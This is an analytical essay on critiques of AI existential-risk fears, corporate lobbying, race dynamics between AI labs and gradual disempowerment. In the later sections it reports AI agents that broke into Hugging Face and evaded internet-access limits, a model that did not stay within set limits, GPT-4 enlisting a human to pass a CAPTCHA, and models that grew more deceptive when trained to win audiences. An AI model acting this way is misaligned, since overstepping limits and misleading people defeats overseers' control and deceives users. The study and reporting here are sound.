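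Pirate Wires' *Robots are Racist* is much less generous. It mocks Gebru for connecting Altman to white supremacy through "a tenuous series of philosophical evolutions dating back over a century". According to this reply, she reasons that utopian thinking began with eugenics, that everyone who works on AGI wants a utopia, and that they are all therefore eugenicists. The abstract says only that discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement, which could be true even if many of its members have none. But the reply is right that a chain of influence more than a century long shows little about what any one person believes today.

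### Becker's ideology of salvation

The science journalist Adam Becker brought a similar case to a wider audience in his book *More Everything Forever* (2025). His list of the ideas behind Silicon Valley's ambitions, as Kirkus Reviews gives it, includes all of the TESCREAL ideologies except Cosmism. He calls them collectively "the ideology of technological salvation" and traces them to science fiction, including its early racist and authoritarian strains. In a complaint close to Cegłowski's about malaria, he writes that a strong longtermist would consider investing in an AI company a more worthwhile humanitarian project than saving lives in the tropics.

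Becker argues about the visions themselves more than Chiang does. Science News' *Tech billionaires’ vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous* reports his conclusion that an ever-growing society in space, served by superintelligent AI, is implausible as well as morally wrong. An argument of this kind should show that a belief is false before asking why clever people hold it. The answer may lie in their hopes or their reading. Chiang mostly begins by asking why they hold it.

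According to Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, the book opens with Yudkowsky, who Altman thinks deserves a Nobel Prize. Yudkowsky fits the charge of utopianism well, because he has looked forward to perfect health, immortality and something better than "mansions with robotic servants for everyone". He is also the best-known person to say that building superintelligence with present methods would kill everybody. His hopes might explain why he became interested in AI, but they gave him good reason to expect it to turn out well. Torres told Truthdig that Yudkowsky became more anxious in the early 2000s, when he began to think that superintelligence might destroy humanity instead of saving it. Wishful thinking is a poor explanation for this change, because he gave up the comforting part of what he believed.

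Soft Machines' *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life* is by a scientist who met some of these people at a futurist weekend in San Francisco in 2005, where he had gone to argue that nanotechnology should be more like biology. He thinks Becker treats the believers fairly and gives them plenty of space to speak for themselves, and he agrees that some of the world's richest men hold beliefs that are "frankly unhinged". His main worry is the huge resources these men are spending because of those beliefs. That worry would be reasonable whether superintelligence is impossible, harmless or lethal.

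## Whether the fear distracts from corporate power

Critics who call the fear of superintelligence a distraction may mean any of three things: that companies spread the fear on purpose to hide what they are doing, that it draws attention away from present harms whether or not anyone intended it to, or that it advertises the product, because a machine that might end the world must be powerful. The linguist Emily Bender combined all three claims when she spoke to the BBC. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her as saying that companies make "unsubstantiated claims of power" and tell people to "look over here" while they damage the environment and exploit workers.

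The claims need separate evidence. A sincere warning can still crowd out other news, and a cynical one may fail to distract anybody.

### Chiang's test for a ploy

Chiang was tempted to call the fear a ploy by Google and Facebook to hide that they were selling their users' data to advertisers. He asked why Facebook didn't offer a paid version without ads, as many app makers did. Meta, Facebook's owner, began selling one in Europe in 2023, after courts and regulators there limited its use of personal data for advertising. That supports his view that companies need outside control.

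Zuckerberg's complacency about AI led Chiang to drop the idea that the warnings were a ploy. Zuckerberg may even have thought that the warnings would hurt him. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg met Musk in 2014 and tried to get him to tone them down, whereas somebody who wanted a distraction would have encouraged him. Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI.

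The same test gives a less clear result today. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which all had AI to sell, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". But Facebook and Amazon, two of the three companies that worried Chiang most, continued to play down the danger. So did Microsoft, whose chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI.

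### Fixing the drains

Cegłowski argues that fear of superintelligence crowds out attention to the harm people do with AI. In the talk on Idle Words, he quotes John Rich's warning that cholera will kill many people if everyone contemplates the infinite instead of fixing the drains. By drains, he means the ways people exploit others with machine learning or carelessly build immoral behaviour into automated systems. He imagines the physicists of 1945 worrying so much about whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere that they forgot they were making nuclear weapons.

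The comparison undercuts the argument that attention to a remote danger distracts from a near one. Hans Bethe, one of the physicists who worked out that a nuclear bomb wouldn't ignite the atmosphere, later campaigned for arms control for decades.

Cegłowski is also talking specifically about the people who run technology companies. He says his industry has created "a very powerful system of social control" and left it to people who are "distracted by a crazy idea". A survey of the public can't show whether he is right about them.

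Cegłowski also argues that belief in superintelligence could do direct harm. If AI improves mainly through more data, anyone who thinks superintelligence is the most important thing in the world has a reason to collect as much data as possible, in as raw a form as possible, and to put microphones in people's homes. This is a good point about belief in superintelligence but a weaker one about fear of it, since enthusiasts have the same reason to collect data. Google also had a simpler reason, to sell advertising.

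### What 10,800 people thought after reading the headlines

Most later critics say that extinction warnings distract the public. Two political scientists in Zurich, Hoes and Gilardi, tested this in three online experiments in the first half of 2024 and reported the results in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part twice.

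One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing certain outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much impact they would have. The outcomes included catastrophes, benefits, and present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

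The table gives the average change in ratings among people who read the extinction headlines.

| What people rated | Scale | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
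| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of them were true, chance alone would make three or four look significant, so they corrected for the number of tests. Only the two figures for existential harm and the February figure for immediate harm remained statistically significant after the correction, and all three are increases.

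Only the fall of 0.42 points in May looks like distraction, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (a corrected P value of 0.051 against 0.05). The June experiment showed a small rise instead. Its reported figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a true fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. However, the June participants were all American, so the experiment can't rule out that the Britons in the May sample reacted differently.

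People also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, even after reading about extinction.

This is good evidence against the idea that frightening people about the far future makes them stop caring about the present. It is weaker evidence about attention, because the researchers asked every participant about immediate harms, and a question about job losses reminds people of them. A newspaper reader who sees five stories about extinction and none about job losses gets no such reminder. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also very different from seeing years of coverage. Hoes made a modest claim in the University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

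Extinction warnings may distract people less than critics assume, because they may not hold people's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They want to mobilize the public, and they complain that campaigns built on existential risk haven't done so for long.

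### Committees, newspapers and grants

A voter can start worrying about extinction without worrying less about present harms, but a legislative committee has limited time for hearings. If it has ten days for AI and spends four on extinction, six are left for other AI issues. But if it would have set aside only five days without the fear of extinction, those other issues have gained a day. The fear crowds out present harms in a legislature if it takes up more hearing time than it adds, and we can't learn whether it does from a survey of the public.

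*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) looks at what politicians did. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement. The paper concludes that the claim of distraction is "largely unsupported". Its examples can be checked independently, which matters because one of its authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extinction risk.

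The examples show that politicians dealt with present harms while people were talking about extinction. They don't show how much more the politicians would have done otherwise. At least one example supports the claim that the fear distracts. At the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023, three of the four discussions of risk were about catastrophic dangers. The organizers said that other forums already dealt with bias and misinformation, which may be true, but heads of government don't attend all of those forums.

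The evidence on whether fear of superintelligence diverts funding from existing harms is limited, but mildly reassuring. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight biased AI, warned in 2023 that talk of hypothetical dangers shifts resources away from existing ones. But the Ford Foundation increased its support for her own organization that year. It had given the group $570,000 for five years in 2021, and in August 2023 gave it $1.33 million for three, almost four times as much per year. One grant can't settle the question, since AI of every kind was attracting more money.

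In public debate, worries about superintelligence and about AI's more immediate harms seem to have helped each other. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) says that until September the backlash against AI centred on lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres, so years of extinction warnings had not pushed these concerns aside. Fortune (2026) argues that Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 warning had to succeed on its merits alone, because there was no meaningful backlash to build on. When researchers resigned with similar warnings in 2026, many people were already angry about data centres. If Fortune is right, anger about immediate harms made people more willing to listen to warnings about superintelligence, which is roughly the reverse of what Cegłowski feared.

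### Fear as advertising

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, published an essay on "criti-hype", criticism that adds to the hype it is meant to counter. Vice devoted a podcast episode to the idea, describing talk of technology ruining us all as "what people tell you when they're selling something". Vice also admitted that it was fond of criti-hype.

Vinsel mainly faults critics for accepting a company's inflated claims about its product and turning the promise into a threat. Critics can do this with any kind of harm. Someone who warns that AI is about to replace every office worker is also telling employers that it can. Chiang's own scenario of "A.I.-supercharged corporations" destroying the working class would likewise be fairly effective at promoting AI to shareholders.

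The columnist Parmy Olson makes the charge against the companies in *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* (2026), where she writes that "Fear, it turns out, is the ultimate sales pitch". She also says that Sam Altman's old talk of existential risk has become passé and that he and his peers have moved on to other dangers, which would mean that fear of superintelligence is not the fear that sells best now.

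Quanta Magazine (2026) gives the best example of a company making its product sound scarier than it was. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its safety report described how the model had got a human worker to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The report left out the prompts and help that people had given the model, which made GPT-4 look more independent than it was, whatever OpenAI's reason for the omission. Quanta Magazine suggests that such stories are "the best advertising money can't buy", and the historian Yuval Noah Harari and others later repeated this one to large audiences.

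If the warnings are advertising, though, they haven't pleased the public. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed how his company could win back people's trust. He thought the fairest criticism of AI companies was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world", and he was tired of hearing about "messaging and marketing". He has an interest in saying so, but he was also admitting that the warnings had not made his company popular.

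OpenAI has gone further and asked people to calm down. Gizmodo calls the early warnings "as much a sales tactic as they were an earnest prediction", but it also reports that in April 2026, after an attack on Altman's home, OpenAI's policy chief Chris Lehane complained that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible". A company that relied on fear to sell its product would not want the fear to stop, and it would have little need to pause its own training, as OpenAI did later that year.

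The advertising may still work on a smaller audience of investors and business customers, who might pay more for a machine that frightens everyone else. Olson and Quanta Magazine give examples of this but don't measure it. A proper test would compare what buyers would pay for the same product with and without a warning about its power.

### What the companies asked governments to do

Critics who call the fear a ploy make two contradictory claims. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes one of them in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, arguing that companies use the fear to avoid regulation. He compares them with the cigarette executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. AI executives, he says, do something new by talking about enormous future dangers instead. In March 2023,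 Musk and others called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of the executives who signed observed it. The European Union was negotiating its AI Act at the time, and politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning and a few seconds later praised the industry's voluntary rules. Kayser-Bril adds that she later pushed to weaken much of the Act.

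In *Selling You The End Of The World*, Bode thinks that executives use the fear to push lawmakers into passing rules that the executives "get to write", which would make it harder for smaller and foreign companies to compete.

Together, the two versions can explain any position a company takes on a law, because opposing it counts as dodging regulation and supporting it counts as capturing the regulator. It is more useful to ask what the company would lose by taking that position.

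OpenAI's early lobbying on the AI Act is consistent with self-interest. In 2022 it argued to European officials that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not count as "high risk", according to documents that *TIME* published the following year. This resembles the tobacco industry's method of playing down the danger, and it came before the 2023 warnings that Kayser-Bril describes. He thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and pushed ahead with it than that they conspired. The Act that passed in 2024 kept its rules on present uses such as hiring software and added duties for makers of the most capable general-purpose models, so the talk of extreme danger didn't spare those companies regulation, at least at first.

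California's SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk that Newsom vetoed in 2024, is harder to explain under either version. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and let them be sued over certain disasters. Fear of advanced AI had produced the bill, and Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed it. If the fear was meant to keep regulators away or to bring in rules convenient for the companies, it did neither here. Their opposition fits ordinary self-interest, and it reflects badly on OpenAI, whose chief executive had asked Congress for regulation a year earlier.

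Musk's and Anthropic's positions on SB 1047 are hard to explain by self-interest. Musk supported the bill even though it would have applied to his own company, xAI. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic may have hoped to gain a reputation for caution, but it was accepting a legal liability that its larger rivals were trying to avoid.

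Since then the industry has put far more money into politics. Leading the Future, founded in August 2025, is a super PAC, a fund that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that it has $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) puts the contribution of Brockman and his wife at $25 million. The group's nonprofit arm opposes state rules on AI and wants Congress to override them, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*.

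This is the clearest case of self-interest in the record, and the donors aren't using fear to pursue it. A technology company can benefit from the complaint that the fear is a distraction, just as it can from the fear itself. Leading the Future promises a "positive, forward-looking agenda", and in January its leaders said that lawmakers "can't afford to be distracted by demagoguery". Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, had also argued that present problems deserved full attention and that predictions about future AI were speculative.

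Public First Action, on the other side, supports candidates who want more government oversight. It has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic's donation fits a sincere fear, since the company is paying for rules that would bind it. It also fits self-interest, because a company that already spends heavily on safety loses less than its competitors when the law requires everyone to do so.

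OpenAI's latest position is just as ambiguous. On 9 September 2026, weeks after it reported on its agents' attack on Hugging Face, it called for mandatory national safety rules. A truly alarmed company would do this, but so would one that preferred a single national law to fifty state ones. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have also backed a state bill, California's SB 813, which is evidence against a wish to keep the states out. But as introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let approved private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits, which any company might like.

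These facts show that the industry has no common strategy of frightening people, because its members have spent tens of millions of dollars against one another. An executive's beliefs can't be inferred from them, since a person can sincerely fear a technology, build it, and oppose a particular law about it.

Sledge (2026) tracked the spending for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes his figures, the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, 42 per cent of it for or against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI regulation bill. Bores lost in June. By late October only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and in November most of the Republicans they backed lost, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general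 election bet lost in South Carolina*. Spending on this scale is the kind of corporate power that Chiang and Cegłowski wanted people to notice, and the spending itself may have helped them notice. Bores told The Intercept that the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

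## What competition does to the companies that build AI

The companies that paid for these campaigns also decide how to train their AI systems, how long to test them and when to release them. Chiang's argument is strongest when applied to these decisions. Bostrom's paperclip story begins with programmers who choose the wrong goal, but it includes no employer or deadline. Chiang says markets don't reward executives for restraint, even when the executives can see where they are heading. If he is right, we should expect AI companies to give up caution when it would make them fall behind their rivals, and the people in charge may well know they are doing it.

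### A race that neither company wants

Suppose two AI companies share a market worth 10 points a year to each. Each company can slow down to test a new model thoroughly before releasing it, or it can race. A company that races takes 6 points of business from a slower rival. Each company that races also creates a risk of disaster, which subtracts 4 points from each company's total.

| | B slows down | B races |
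|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 0, B gets 12 |
| A races | A gets 12, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B slows down, A gets 12 points by racing and 10 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by slowing down. A therefore races whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. They end up with 2 points each, although each would have got 10 if both had slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

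This can happen even if both companies have insight. Both chief executives can study the table, see that they are heading for 2 points and say so in public, but racing still gives each company 2 points more than slowing down. A would slow down if it cared enough about B's losses. A's racing lowers B's score by 10 points, so A would have to value each of B's points at more than a fifth of one of its own. A chief executive might care that much, but the shareholders might then seek a replacement.

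An enforced rule changes the result even if the companies' goals stay the same. If a regulator fines any company that races 5 points, racing against a slow rival brings 7 points instead of 12, which is less than the 10 for slowing down. Racing against a rival that also races brings −3, which is less than the 0 for slowing down. Both companies therefore slow down, and neither pays the fine. A fine of just over 2 points would be enough if inspectors caught every offender, but it would have to be over 4 if they caught only half. A company can sensibly ask for such a rule and still keep racing as long as there isn't one.

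A promise can sometimes deter companies from racing as well as a fine would. Suppose the companies play again every year, and each promises to slow down for as long as the other does. Breaking the promise gains a company 2 points once and loses it 8 in every later year, so it has no reason to break the promise if there is always at least a one in five chance of another year. This only works if each company can see what the other is doing. It also fails if a company thinks that winning this year would put it too far ahead for anyone to catch, as people who expect an intelligence explosion do.

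The writer Nicholas Carr has applied Bostrom's story to this race. *Is AI the Paperclip?* (Nielsen, 2026) quotes his view that the story is a fable about "people making AIs". Carr asks whether we are not already "madly harvesting the world's resources" to optimize artificial intelligence. His paperclip is AI itself, rather than the market share that companies maximize in Chiang's version. Carr calls the effort monomaniacal, but the two companies in the game build AI as fast as they can without being obsessed with anything, and both would prefer to build it more slowly.

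### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic made a promise that should have been hard to keep in such a race. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy set levels of capability and the protections each would require. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic hoped to start a "race to the top", and to some extent it did, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

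Anthropic dropped the promise on 24 February 2026. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

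Anthropic's new commitments depend on what its competitors do. If the company has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it loses the lead. If all its close competitors can make such arguments about their own models, it will delay until it matches them. It does not promise to delay when a close competitor is careless.

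In the game's terms, Anthropic promises to slow down if B does, or if B is too far behind to matter. This is a reasonable strategy, similar to the one that works when the game repeats. But it doesn't cover the case where B is not far behind and keeps going, which is when slowing down would hurt the company most. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, as any company is. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

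Competition was not the whole explanation. In its announcement Anthropic (2026) named three problems:

- Its tests could no longer show that the biological risk from its models was low, but they couldn't show that it was high either. A laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were available by the time it ended.
- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- Some protections might be impossible for one company to provide. The think tank RAND had described one standard of security, designed to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

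A company with no competitors would still have had trouble with the tests and the hackers, but it could have waited for better tests and better security. Competition makes waiting harder because a company that waits risks falling behind its rivals.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote about it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He says that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that people wrongly took it for an unbreakable vow. He also doesn't think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, although Anthropic describes a collective action problem in its own document. He strongly denies that today's situation is a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning".

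His objection further weakens the case for voluntary restraint. B doesn't believe in the danger, so it doesn't count the 4-point losses. It now expects 10 points whether both companies slow down or both race, so it gains nothing from an agreement. If it hopes to overtake A, it prefers the race. No promise by A will persuade B to slow down, and B will probably lobby against any rule that might make it do so.

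Karnofsky also describes how the old promise affected people's judgement. Announcing that a model had crossed certain thresholds would have obliged Anthropic to pause or slow down, which would have badly hurt the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the capabilities in question. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions, but his account is close to what Chiang said capitalism does to executives, and it comes from someone inside a company unusually concerned with safety. Karnofsky's solution was to have Anthropic promise less about how it would respond to a danger, which leaves it freer to report one.

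After the change, the blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider AI companies' safety promises worthless. Calling them worthless goes too far, because the old policy led Anthropic to build filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made the filters so robust without something like that policy. The promise worked while it was practical to keep, but Anthropic withdrew it when it expected that keeping it might mean stopping for years.

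### OpenAI's investors

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. When it took money from investors in 2019, it capped their profits. In December 2024 its board said that the company needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors providing that much wanted conventional shares. OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025 by turning its business into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public purpose alongside profit.

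OpenAI's original plan would also have ended the nonprofit's control over the business. The company abandoned that part in May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit kept the right to appoint the directors, along with about a quarter of the shares. The attorneys general therefore helped preserve one restraint on the company, although the need to raise money removed another.

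### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in the summer of 2026, which suggests that competition is not the only influence on these companies. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

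In September an OpenAI agent got around the limits on its internet access during training. The company then announced a wider pause, which covered training and tool use by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release, planned for October, of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set for it.

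These decisions are evidence against the bleakest reading of Chiang, but they are consistent with the game. An AI system that attacks other companies may bring its developer lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. If those losses exceed 2 points, even a selfish company slows down without a rule. The August pauses therefore show that companies respond to harm they expect to pay for. They are weaker evidence of how companies respond to harm that falls on other people, or that would come too late for anyone to sue.

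OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint, because the company held back a finished product while Anthropic and Google kept announcing new ones. OpenAI may have been protecting itself here too, since customers don't want a model that goes beyond its instructions.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, addressed the race on 12 September in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier and promised to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though Meta too had delayed a model over safety concerns.

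Anthropic's choice to admit evaluators on its own is what we would expect from the game. Admitting them sets a company back less than slowing down would, and it lets competitors check whether the company is keeping its word. Slowing down would be a large sacrifice, so Amodei wants companies to do it together.

On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A company could honour every provision and still race the others. The auditors might make later promises easier to trust, but they cannot impose fines, so they would not deter a company that expected to win outright.

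Amodei and Altman have shown insight in Chiang's sense by questioning the race in public, so he was wrong if he meant that people in their position can't conceive of moderation. But the companies have mostly acted on that insight where they had little to lose by holding back or where their own systems had already done damage. In other cases, they want someone to restrain their competitors too. This supports Chiang's economic argument but weakens his remedy of asking companies to wake up, because companies that have done so still need a rule.

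Such a rule could easily come too late. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. The rule would also have to apply to every serious competitor. An American fine doesn't affect a Chinese company that sells elsewhere, which is one reason Amodei's list ends with global cooperation.

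### Disaster without a villain

Some of the researchers most worried about AI had made their own economic argument well before this. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano began his March 2019 post *What failure looks like* by rejecting the usual picture of a malicious machine that surprises its creators. He thought a more realistic failure would have two parts.

In the first part, machine learning makes people much better at getting whatever they can measure. A police force can measure reported crimes more easily than safety, and a company can measure profit more easily than the good it does its customers. For a while, improving the measure also serves the goal. Eventually it becomes easier to discourage people from reporting crimes than to prevent crime, or to manipulate customers than to serve them. This is the problem of proxy objectives again, but it is spread across a whole society,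 so there is no single machine that people could switch off to stop it.

In the second part, training produces systems with "greedy" patterns of behaviour that tend to increase their own influence. Christiano compares this with competitive economies and natural ecosystems, where whatever is good at spreading becomes common. Such systems would behave well as long as doing so gained them influence, and might then fail suddenly and all at once. So fifteen months after Chiang's essay, Christiano accepted much of its diagnosis but still expected the machines to be dangerous.

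Christiano explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) why people might not be able to change course. He imagined a society that had handed its work to 100 billion AI "employees". Nobody would have another way to get the work done. He said the system as a whole could also prevent people from undoing the change, because almost everyone doing anything in the world would by then be an AI that didn't want it undone.

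The AI researcher Andrew Critch went further in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a March 2021 post with several stories in which humanity dies out and no single person or machine is the cause. In one, companies automate until they form a "production web" that trades with itself and needs nothing from outside. It gradually uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water.

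Critch blames a kind of process that is "not particularly sensitive to which agents carry out which parts", in a passage quoted by Oregon State University's *AI alignment reading group*. He gives wars and economies as obvious examples, and the race game is another. If A's chief executive resigned in protest, the next one would face the same payoffs. Chiang blamed the character of the people in charge, but on Critch's account replacing them would change very little.

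### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, turned this line of thought into an argument with six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People influence these systems on purpose, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the systems need human work and human thought.
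3. If AI takes over the work and the thinking, people lose some of both kinds of influence, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another. A company that grows rich by automating can spend the money on changing the law, and so grow richer.
6. If the systems drift far enough, people may no longer be able to command resources or influence events, and in the end they may be unable to keep themselves alive.

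The second step is the most original. Kulveit and colleagues point out that about 60 per cent of American national income has gone to labour for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. You can buy a cup of coffee because you have money, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. The economy meets people's needs partly because it can't run without them, which we rarely notice because it has always been true.

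Competition drives the third step, because a company that insists on close human oversight of every decision would lose business to companies that let AI systems decide faster. This has the same structure as the race game, with "keep people in charge" replacing "slow down".

The outcome might look like prosperity for a long time. People could live comfortably on dividends or a basic income while almost all economic activity went into building and running AI systems. In the worse version, AI companies outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people can't afford even necessities although the economy is very rich.

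This argument weakens Chiang's Denmark test. He thought people with strong safety nets would have much less to fear from new technology, but Kulveit and colleagues give a reason those safety nets might not last. A state that depends on taxes from its citizens' wages needs those citizens to be healthy, educated and reasonably content. If it depended mainly on taxes from AI profits, it would have little incentive to represent them. Denmark's citizens would then have to defend their welfare state with much less bargaining power.

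Like Chiang's essay on McKinsey, the argument doesn't depend on machines disobeying people. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient" to prevent this outcome, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume technical progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. That assumption is questionable, because people who lose their jobs keep their votes, at least at first, and may well use them to interrupt the progress. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. The companies' election spending in 2026 shows that they are willing to do this, but its mixed results suggest that spending can't yet secure the outcomes they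 want.

### Models trained to win customers

The fourth step is the easiest to test, and two researchers at Stanford have begun to test it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to compete for customers, votes and attention, then counted how often the models misled people. The title refers to "Meditations on Moloch", Scott Alexander's 2014 essay about competition that forces everyone to sacrifice what they value.

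El and Zou used two small models that anyone can download, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Each model wrote pairs of sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, or posts about real news stories. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played an audience of twenty people, who chose the message they preferred from each pair, and El and Zou trained the model on the winners. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of both messages. The training rewarded appeal to the audience and never lying as such, and the instructions told the models to remain truthful.

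El and Zou then had each trained model compete against its untrained counterpart on new material, and used GPT-4o to look for false or misleading claims. The table gives the results for the version that included the audience's thoughts. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55 per cent of its contests.

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
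|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases. The product description for a watch case didn't mention a material, and neither did the untrained model, but the trained model praised the case's soft silicone. When a news story reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, the trained model wrote 80. Populist language also became more common, rising from about 27 to 30 per cent of Qwen's campaign statements and from 23 to 25 per cent of Llama's.

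The paper's summary sounds more alarming than its table. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose by 188.6 per cent, but that means about 3 more false posts in every hundred. Llama's fell by 29 per cent, which the summary leaves out. The summary also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two training runs. In the run with that sales gain, deception rose by 5.7 per cent.

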